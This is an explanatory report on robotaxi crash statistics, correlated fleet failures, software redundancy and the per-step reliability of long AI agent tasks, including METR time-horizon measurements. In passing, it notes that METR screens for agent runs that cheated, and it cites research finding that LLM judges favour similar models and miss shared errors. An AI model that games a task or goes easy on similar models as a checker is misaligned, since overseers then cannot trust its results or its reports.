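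Such a benchmark would also be impractical to run at the necessary scale. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one in 3.6 billion would require about 11 billion independent decisions without an injury-causing error, and testers would have to know which errors would have caused an injury. The rate also depends on how often the software makes decisions. If Waymo ran the same software logic twice as often, at 20 times a second, and the car drove exactly as before, the rate would halve to one in 7.2 billion while the number of crashes stayed the same.

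### Deaths

At least three fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymos. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing a passenger in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. In its report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, Waymo said its car was yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing (2025) reported that the motorcyclist fell into the next lane, where another driver ran over him and fled. In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, according to Ardary (2026) in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*.

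None of these accounts describes the Waymo as starting the crash. But the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit by someone else, so a fair comparison has to count such deaths.

The Dallas crash falls outside the period and the five areas, leaving two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been in about six, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it.

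Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, saying it hasn't driven enough miles. Two deaths also raise Kalra and Paddock's requirement from 275 million miles to about 580 million. For now, the evidence that Waymo prevents deaths comes from less severe crashes and from simulation. In Waymo's simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, but the results are consistent with the large reduction in intersection crashes.

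### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chose the methods, employs many of the researchers and supplies the mileage. It replies that the law requires companies to report these crashes, that journals have reviewed its methods, and that anyone can download the data. The IIHS study doesn't depend on Waymo's benchmark, but it still uses Waymo's mileage and descriptions of its own crashes. Teoh and Kidd also wrote guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers. Independent mileage data would help most, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) criticizes the federal system for not requiring companies to report mileage.

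Streetsblog NYC (2026) objects that streets haven't become safer where Waymo operates. San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, and pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. Waymo drove only about one in 3,700 of the Phoenix area's surface-street miles in 2023, so the Phoenix figures are almost no evidence about its safety. The objection is stronger for San Francisco. By Waymo's benchmark, its cars avoided about 400 injury crashes in the Bay Area in the 18 months to June 2026, which might be enough to show up in the city's totals. But changes in traffic or policing could hide a reduction of that size, and there would be no reduction if Waymo's trips mostly replaced walking and public transport.

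That possibility matters because even a safe car adds some risk to a trip that would otherwise not have involved one. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, so it reduces total injury crashes if at least 18% of its miles replace human driving, ignoring the risks of walking and cycling. This seems likely, though the crash data can't show it.

Waymo also drives many miles with nobody inside. Of the 64 reportable crashes, 31 involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car had passengers. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes with passengers, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that deploy an airbag are down by a similar amount.

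Waymo's cars also drive some miles without passengers, which makes the reduction per trip smaller. California data for September 2025 show about 1.4 miles of Waymo driving for each mile a passenger traveled. For someone who would otherwise drive alone, the reduction per mile traveled is therefore about 75% rather than 82%.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because some drivers are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo argues that comparing its cars with everyone on the road measures the effect of introducing them. That is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a careful, sober person. Too little is known about how far such people drive to calculate their crash rate.

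The counts also leave out harm from crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. In October 2025, a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways took a wrong turn onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, leaving two passengers with back pain. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash. Waymo replies that police data leave out human drivers in the same position, so the comparison stays fair. That is true, but the counts still omit the passengers' injuries. Crashes of this kind seem to be uncommon, since Understanding AI found only two among its 78.

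Other harms involve no crash. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion in Dallas until a deputy constable drove it away. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) also lists injuries to Waymo's test drivers from sudden braking. An estimate of total harm would need a separate category for each of these and another for times when many cars stop at once.

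### Tesla and the use of intervention rates

Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million miles without a supervisor in the car by October 2026, a distance Waymo covers in less than a week. Over that distance, human drivers in Austin would have about 11 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's cars would have about two. Tesla has therefore driven far enough to show a large reduction in injury crashes, if it has achieved one. Human drivers would have only about 0.6 serious injury crashes over the same distance, so Tesla's mileage is too low to show a reduction in those, even if it has had none.

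The larger problem is that Tesla redacts the descriptions of its crashes, so nobody outside the company can sort them the way Teoh and colleagues sorted Waymo's. According to Understanding AI, Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. But it had a supervisor in every car until January 2026, so little of that record covers unsupervised miles.

The news site Electrek estimated in January 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis had one crash per 55,000 miles, compared with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. This comparison has the same flaw as the top row of the IIHS table, because it includes all of Tesla's reported crashes but only the human crashes reported to police. Waymo's equivalent figure for 2021 to 2024 is one per 134,000 miles, under rules that required companies to report more minor incidents than the current rules do.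 Tesla's early record looks worse than Waymo's, but the severity of its crashes is unknown.

Chinese operators report mileage, but the Chinese government doesn't publish the crash data needed to calculate a crash rate. In February 2026, for example, Baidu's Apollo Go announced that it had logged more than 118 million driverless miles.

When an operator has few driverless miles, people often look at interventions instead. Developers of automated cars call it a disengagement when a safety driver takes over or the software hands back control. These happen far more often than crashes, so a rate takes only a few thousand miles to measure. Converting it into harm requires two more quantities:

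**crashes per mile without a supervisor = interventions per mile × share that prevented a crash + crashes per mile that the supervisor didn't prevent**

Suppose a supervisor takes over once every 10,000 miles and no injury crashes happen. If one takeover in ten prevented an injury crash, the car would have one such crash every 100,000 miles without the supervisor, which is worse than the human benchmark of one per 265,000. If only one takeover in 1,000 prevented an injury crash, the car would have one every 10 million miles, far better than Waymo. The intervention rate is the same in both cases. To estimate the share of takeovers that prevented an injury crash, a developer has to simulate what would have happened after each one.

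Intervention rates are useful for tracking one system over time, if the roads and the instructions to supervisors stay the same. A falling rate then suggests that the software is improving, and the rate directly measures how much human work the system needs. Intervention rates are much less useful for comparing companies, because a cautious supervisor takes over more often, and a company can lower its rate by choosing easier roads or telling supervisors to wait longer before taking over.

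For a driverless car, the nearest equivalent is a request for remote help. Waymo's remote workers respond to these requests and suggest what the car should do, but don't drive it. Waymo can use the number of requests to work out how many workers it needs, but not how often the car would have hurt someone, because a car usually stops and waits when its software is uncertain. The dangerous cases are more likely to be those in which the software doesn't detect that the car needs help.

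Interventions also become a worse measure as the software improves. A supervisor who rarely has anything to do pays less attention, so the last term in the formula can grow while the intervention rate falls. In Atlanta in January 2026, a safety driver for the shuttle company May Mobility fell asleep with one hand on the steering wheel. The hand kept the car from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant.

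## When a whole robotaxi fleet fails at once

A company's average crash rate is the same whether its cars fail one at a time over a year or all on one evening. Between December 2025 and November 2026, robotaxis from two companies failed in groups on three occasions. Hardly anyone seems to have been hurt, but these failures show how a minor fault in one car becomes serious when a hundred cars have it at once.

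### Wuhan, March 2026

At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go were blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes cars stopped in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Reuters (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in the city, so perhaps a tenth of them stopped.

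The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary cause. The most specific explanation comes from a commentary, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), which says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and followed a risk-minimizing rule to stop where they were. This fits one passenger's account, in which a customer-service worker blamed a network fault.

The police reported no injuries. The doors opened, but some passengers stayed inside because of heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. The ifeng commentary reports that several drivers rear-ended stopped cars and that one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road. Another passenger called customer service more than 20 times before getting an answer, according to a separate ifeng report.

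Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. China also stopped authorizing robotaxis for several months, until July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. The cars returned to three outlying districts in August. In September, FintecDaily (2026) reported that Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause or what it had changed. Nobody outside the company can therefore judge whether the fleet could fail the same way again.

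### San Francisco, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. In answer to questions from California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that the way is clear, and the car waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began arriving much faster than usual, the waits grew, and cars stood at intersections in traffic that was already bad. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55.

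The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo logged as needing outside help. The average car made about two such stops, and over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some accounts misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area. Waymo points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

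A few of the stops caused most of the known harm. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that at least three Waymos obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters' routes to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

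As its main correction, Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out and alert every car there at once. The cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its director of product management told the city (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now also sets off an internal alarm.

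### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone on a Phoenix freeway. Five more did the same on April 19. On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Twelve of these 13 entries therefore happened on two days. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the 13 and mentions "other events" without counting them.

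According to Waymo, the software failed to recognize the zone, gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard, or both. The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* found no reports of injuries or deaths.

Waymo carried out the recall remotely, updating the software on all its driverless cars between June 16 and June 29. The new software is better at recognizing construction zones, ranks them above other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Freeway driving resumed on June 25, and public rides followed in late July.

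It happened again on November 5, when three Waymos drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, California. A day later, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Waymo also paused freeway rides everywhere else. It had already changed how it handled freeway closures after the Phoenix entries in April, and that change was the second correction that did not fully fix the problem.

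### Why copies of a program fail together

Many cars fail together only if they share a weakness and encounter a condition that triggers it. In Wuhan, that condition was apparently the loss of one cloud service. It was a power cut in San Francisco and a row of cones in the work zones.

Human drivers can also face the same problem at the same time. The power cut jammed San Francisco's streets with ordinary cars as well as Waymos. But people differ in habits and attention, so when a traffic light is out, some hesitate and others go. Hundreds of robotaxis running the same program respond in much the same way, and they all rely on the same remote workers for help.

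The cars can meet the condition at different times. A lane closure stays in place for hours, and every Waymo that reaches it runs the same software. If one Waymo drives through the cones by mistake, the next is much more likely to do the same. Among human drivers the increase is only slight, perhaps because the cones are badly placed.

Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo owns its cars and updated them all in two weeks. Correcting a bad habit in 3,871 human drivers would mean reaching each of them, and some would ignore the correction.

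But updates can spread faults just as quickly. In an earlier recall, over school buses, the faulty software began with a release on August 20, 2025 and ended with one on November 5, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. On September 22, one of the cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Any car that ran this software for the whole period had the fault for 11 weeks.

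### The beta-factor model

Engineers have a simple way to estimate how much protection a backup loses to shared causes. The beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for nuclear reactors, splits the failures of each channel (a sensor, a pump, a computer) into two groups. A share β comes from causes that disable every channel at once, and the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability q when needed:

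**P(both channels fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²**

If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands (q = 0.001) and no failures are shared, both channels fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of the failures are shared, shared failures alone disable both channels once in 10,000 demands (0.1 × 0.001). Independent failures that happen to coincide add less than 1% to that rate.

| Share of failures that are shared (β) | Both of two channels fail | All three of three channels fail |
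|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Once β is 10%, adding a third channel barely reduces joint failures. Improving the individual channels so that q falls tenfold reduces joint failures only tenfold, instead of a hundredfold. The money is better spent on reducing β, for example by giving the channels separate power supplies.

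The IEC 61508 checklist for estimating β gives values from about 0.5% to 10% for hardware. Two identical copies of software that receive the same input have a β of 100% for a software fault.

The model is crude for large groups because it assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group. The Wuhan failure seems to have stopped only about a tenth of the local fleet. More detailed models give separate probabilities to failures of two channels, three channels and so on, but they need joint-failure data, which are usually scarce. In practice, analysts often set β by judgment.

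### Do separately written programs fail independently?

One way to reduce β for software is to have different people write each version. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested how well this works, using 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. The programs used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

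Across a million further inputs, six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, that would have happened on about 126. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students didn't need to copy each other for this to happen. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input, and q its average over all inputs. Then:

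**P(two separately written programs both fail) = q² + variance of θ**

The programs would fail independently only if every input were equally hard. The same reasoning explains why a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame tends to miss that person in the next.

Algirdas Avižienis had developed the method of running several versions side by side. He and his colleagues objected that the experiment didn't follow the method's rules for specifying, isolating and testing the versions. More careful development might well have produced fewer shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether the versions fail independently, and had never claimed that extra versions are useless.

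In their data, an average program failed about once in 1,430 inputs, while an average group of three programs with majority voting failed about once in 27,000, or 19 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed roughly 650 times less often than a single program. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 34.

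AI models from different companies also share errors, as image-recognition networks do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that models used as judges favor models like themselves.

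The 60% is how often the two models' errors match when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it isn't a β. It also comes from answering test questions, which is very different from driving. But a developer who uses one model to check another should measure how often the checker misses the errors that the first model actually makes.

### When the same number of stops does more harm

In the basic harm formula, correlation between failures doesn't change the expected harm as long as each failure does the same harm. But a robotaxi that blocks a street can do more harm when others are blocking streets too. Suppose an ambulance has two routes to a patient. If 100 cars stop on 100 different days, one route is always open, but if they all stop on the same evening, they may block both.

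A simple cost function adds a charge for each pair of cars that are stopped at the same time:

**cost of n simultaneous stops = a × n + b × n(n − 1) / 2**

In an example with invented figures, each stop costs $50 and each pair of simultaneous stops adds $20. If 100 stops are spread over a year with no overlap, they cost $5,000, but if they all happen at once, they form 4,950 pairs and cost $104,000.

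The expected cost now depends on how often cars stop together. The table uses a fleet of 100 cars, each with a 1% chance of stopping on any given day:

| How stops are related | Expected stops per day | Expected pairs per day | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.5 | $60 |
| Correlation of 0.1 between any two cars | 1 | 5.4 | $158 |
| All cars stop together | 1 | 49.5 | $1,040 |

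All three fleets have the same failure probability, and no test on a single car could distinguish them. Yet one fleet costs 17 times as much to run as another.

The actual harm doesn't always grow like this. Seven cars queuing in one closed lane block hardly more road than one does, and a single crew can deal with all of them. In San Francisco, however, Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote workers who treat each car as a separate problem may have trouble clearing them. The cars also stopped during a power cut. A city needs its ambulances and fire engines most at such times, so even one stopped car does more harm than it would on a normal evening.

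### Limiting the size of a joint failure

A staged release sends new software to a small part of the fleet first. Suppose an update contains a fault that shows up once in 10,000 hours of driving, and each car drives 20 hours a day. If all 3,000 cars get the update together, the fault appears about 42 times in the first week. If only 300 cars get it that week, the fault appears about four times, and there is a 98.5% chance of seeing it at least once before the other 2,700 cars are updated. With only 30 cars, the chance is 34%, so the first stage can be too small.

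Staging finds a fault only if the condition that triggers it occurs during the trial. For example, a week-long trial without a power cut can't show how the fleet would handle one. Some faults depend on the size of the fleet. A rule that makes cars request help at dark traffic signals works when thirty cars ask, because they get quick answers, but fails when hundreds ask. An operator can look for such faults by deliberately cutting the connection or simulating a surge of requests.

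California also issues permits in stages. A company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy light vehicles, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a given failure shows only that the failure happens less than about once in 17,000 miles. A few cars can cover that distance, and their record would provide little evidence of how a large fleet behaves in a blackout.

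A limit on fleet size also limits the worst case. If harm comes mainly from pairs of stopped cars, half as many cars do about a quarter of the harm. An application by SFMTA, San Francisco's transportation agency, shows that the city objected when the state approved Waymo's commercial service with no limit on the number of cars. After the blackout, an Uber and Lyft driver proposed that self-driving cars make up no more than 5% of the state's rideshare vehicles, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. But by Waymo's benchmark, a cap would lead to about three more injury crashes for each million miles that people drive instead of its cars.

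Dividing the same number of cars between two companies with separate software would roughly halve the expected harm from pairs. There would be twice as many failures, but each would involve half as many cars and so about a quarter as many pairs. The split helps when the cause is inside one company, such as a broken server, but much less when a power cut affects both fleets on the same evening.

The cars in a fleet also share a pool of remote workers. Waymo had 70 of them for about 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Suppose each car normally needs help once an hour and each request takes a minute. Then 50 workers are busy and 20 are free. Now suppose a blackout causes 800 cars to need help after every four minutes of driving. If the other 2,200 cars still need help once an hour, 33 workers remain for the 800, and they can handle 33 requests a minute.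 Each of the 800 cars then gets help only once every 24 minutes. It drives for four minutes, waits for 19 and gets help for one. At any moment, about 670 of the 800 cars are standing still.

Avoiding the queue would take almost 200 workers, most of whom would have nothing to do on ordinary days. Sending one message to the whole area, as Waymo does, is much cheaper but works only in situations the company has anticipated. In other situations, emergency crews need a way to get past the cars. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules that require operators to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and let officials electronically order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. The electronic order would help little if the cars had lost their connection, as in Wuhan.

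A backup for a fleet-wide failure has to work without whatever failed. China's draft national standard for automated driving, completed in June 2026, requires the car's own system to handle the situation when communication is unstable or remote help fails. Stopping in the lane is a tolerable safe state for one car but not for a hundred, so the onboard system should at least be able to reach the side of the road or leave an elevated highway.

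A second version of the software is a weaker backup because both versions can have the same fault. Waymo's May 2026 recall over flooded roads covered 3,791 systems from both its fifth and sixth generations, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Waymo said it left the newer generation out of its work-zone recall because those cars couldn't yet drive on freeways without a driver. That reason is no evidence that they would have recognized the cones, although InsideEVs expected them to be free of the fault because the recall left them out.

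A fault in the cars' software doesn't disable human responders, who were the final backup in San Francisco. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved about 60 cars, and emergency crews moved two more by hand. The emergency crews had to leave other work to do this, on an evening when they were already busy because of the same power cut.

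## The per-step reliability that long AI agent tasks require

Like cars in a fleet that share a fault, the steps of a long job can fail together, because each step builds on the ones before it. An AI agent is a language model that works through a job by calling software tools. If it makes an unnoticed mistake at step 12 of 1,000, the remaining 988 steps may be wasted.

In the simplest model, every step has to succeed, each has the same probability p of succeeding, and the steps are independent. The chance of completing n steps is then:

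**P(task succeeds) = p^n**

Solving for the error rate gives the most errors per step that a target allows:

**allowed error rate per step = 1 − P^(1/n) ≈ −ln(P) / n**

Here P is the target probability of success for the whole task. For 99% success over 1,000 steps, the allowed error rate per step is 0.01005 / 1,000, or about one error in 100,000 steps.

| Steps in the task | 50% task success | 90% task success | 99% task success |
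|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 error in 145 steps | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,950 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,440 | 1 in 9,490 | 1 in 99,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1.44 million | 1 in 9.49 million | 1 in 99.5 million |

An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right would finish a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time. Raising task success from 50% to 99% requires cutting errors by a factor of 69, however long the task is.

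A mistake that the agent fixes before it matters doesn't count as an error here. So an agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 steps and fixes 99% of its mistakes in time also meets the limit of one error in 100,000 steps.

### How METR measures the length of a task

Steps are hard to count in office work because one agent may write a program in a single action while another makes 20 small edits. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time human experts need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

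METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results automatically. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For other tasks it relies on estimates. Each AI agent then gets six runs at every task. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR fits a curve to the results:

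**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^k)**

Here t is how long the task takes a person, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which success on the same curve is 80%. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours.

In February 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. METR (2026) then corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test contained few very long tasks and the model passed most of them.

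Stronger models have made the problem worse. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new round adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

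The human completion times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double is more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

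### The half-life model

A 50% horizon is of little use to someone who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from one to the other. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, given that it has got that far. This chance is the hazard, and if it is constant, success follows the same law as radioactive decay:

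**P(success) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)**

This is p^n with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate q follows:

**T(q) = T₅₀ × ln(q) / ln(0.5)**

The 80% horizon is then about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon 1/69, and the 99.9% horizon 1/693.

Ord tested the prediction on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR had measured 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Across six agents, the half-life curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one parameter instead of two. However, Ord judged the fit by eye and called for a formal test.

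A year later, the two curves no longer agree. METR's two published horizons for a model determine its whole curve, so both can be extended to higher success rates:

| Model and curve | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, half-life | 59 min | 19 min | 51 s | 5 s |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's curve | 59 min | 15 min | 38 s | 4 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6, half-life | 14.5 h | 4 h 40 min | 13 min | 75 s |
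| Claude Opus 4.6, METR's curve | 14.5 h | 1 h 3 min | 9 s | 0.1 s |

For Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon is 13 minutes on one curve and 9 seconds on the other, but neither figure was measured. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks and because a few broken tasks could change the result.

The disagreement matters at ordinary success rates too. If a company gives Opus 4.6 a hundred one-hour tasks a day, the half-life model predicts about five failures and METR's curve predicts about 20. (The figures are METR's from before the correction. If the 50% horizon is really 12 hours and the 80% horizon barely moved, the 80% horizon is still only 9% of the 50% one, against the 32% that the half-life model predicts.)

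The gap also affects how soon an agent will be reliable enough for a given job. In the half-life model, each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten, and recovering the original length takes 3.3 doublings. Ord assumed a doubling every seven months and got about two years per nine. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which shortens the wait to 14 months. Both estimates assume that the horizons for all success rates grow at the same pace. METR expects them to, and found similar trends at 50% and 80%. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, however, the 50% horizon grew about fifteenfold and the 80% horizon only fourfold, though METR changed its set of tasks in between. If that pattern continues, each additional nine will take longer than 14 months.

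### Why the hazard seems to fall

Opus 4.6 fails more often on one-hour tasks than the half-life model predicts from its 50% horizon, so its hazard is higher in the first hour than afterwards. Other analyses also point to an uneven hazard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, whereas under a constant hazard a 30-minute task would have 15 times as many chances to go wrong as a 2-minute one.

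People's success rates also decline slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's data, humans succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. If their hazard rate were constant, they would succeed on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better than AI agents at repairing earlier mistakes.

The falling hazard may also be an effect of averaging. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half a half-life of 10 hours. An agent will succeed on 47% of one-hour tasks, nearly all of them from the easy half. It will succeed on 44% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard would give 22%. The hazard is constant within each task, but the average hazard appears to fall because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, leaving mostly easy ones.

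Tasks of similar length differ widely in how reliably a model completes them. METR reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, we would expect six successes in six runs on only one task in 64.

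An operator needs to know which explanation is right. If the hazard falls during a task, an agent that has worked well for three hours deserves more trust than one that has just started. If the fall comes from averaging over easier and harder tasks, three good hours only suggest that this was one of the easier ones. Scores for whole tasks can't distinguish between the two explanations because they don't show when the agent went wrong.

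### Whether errors lead to more errors

The hazard could also rise. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that success falls faster than p^n on long tasks because a confused agent tends to stay confused. They ran ten models with downloadable weights on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for 23,392 runs in total. They divided the tasks into four groups by how long they take a human: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours.

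Khanal and colleagues treat a long task as equivalent to four short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so it should have succeeded on 0.758^4, or 33%, of those in the 30-minute to 2-hour group. It managed 22.2%. But the same calculation for all ten models doesn't support the general claim:

| Model | Short tasks | Predicted for long tasks | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
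| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted, and GLM-4.5 Air fell short by less than its margin of error. Khanal and colleagues' other example, Mistral Nemo, fell well below the prediction on medium tasks (12.1% against a predicted 28.6%) but not on long ones.

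The evidence against a rising hazard is even stronger when task length is measured in human time. Tasks in the longest group take people at least 24 times as long as those in the shortest. DeepSeek V3 scored 92.9% on the shortest tasks. If its hazard were constant, it would score at most 17% on the longest, but it scored 79.8%.

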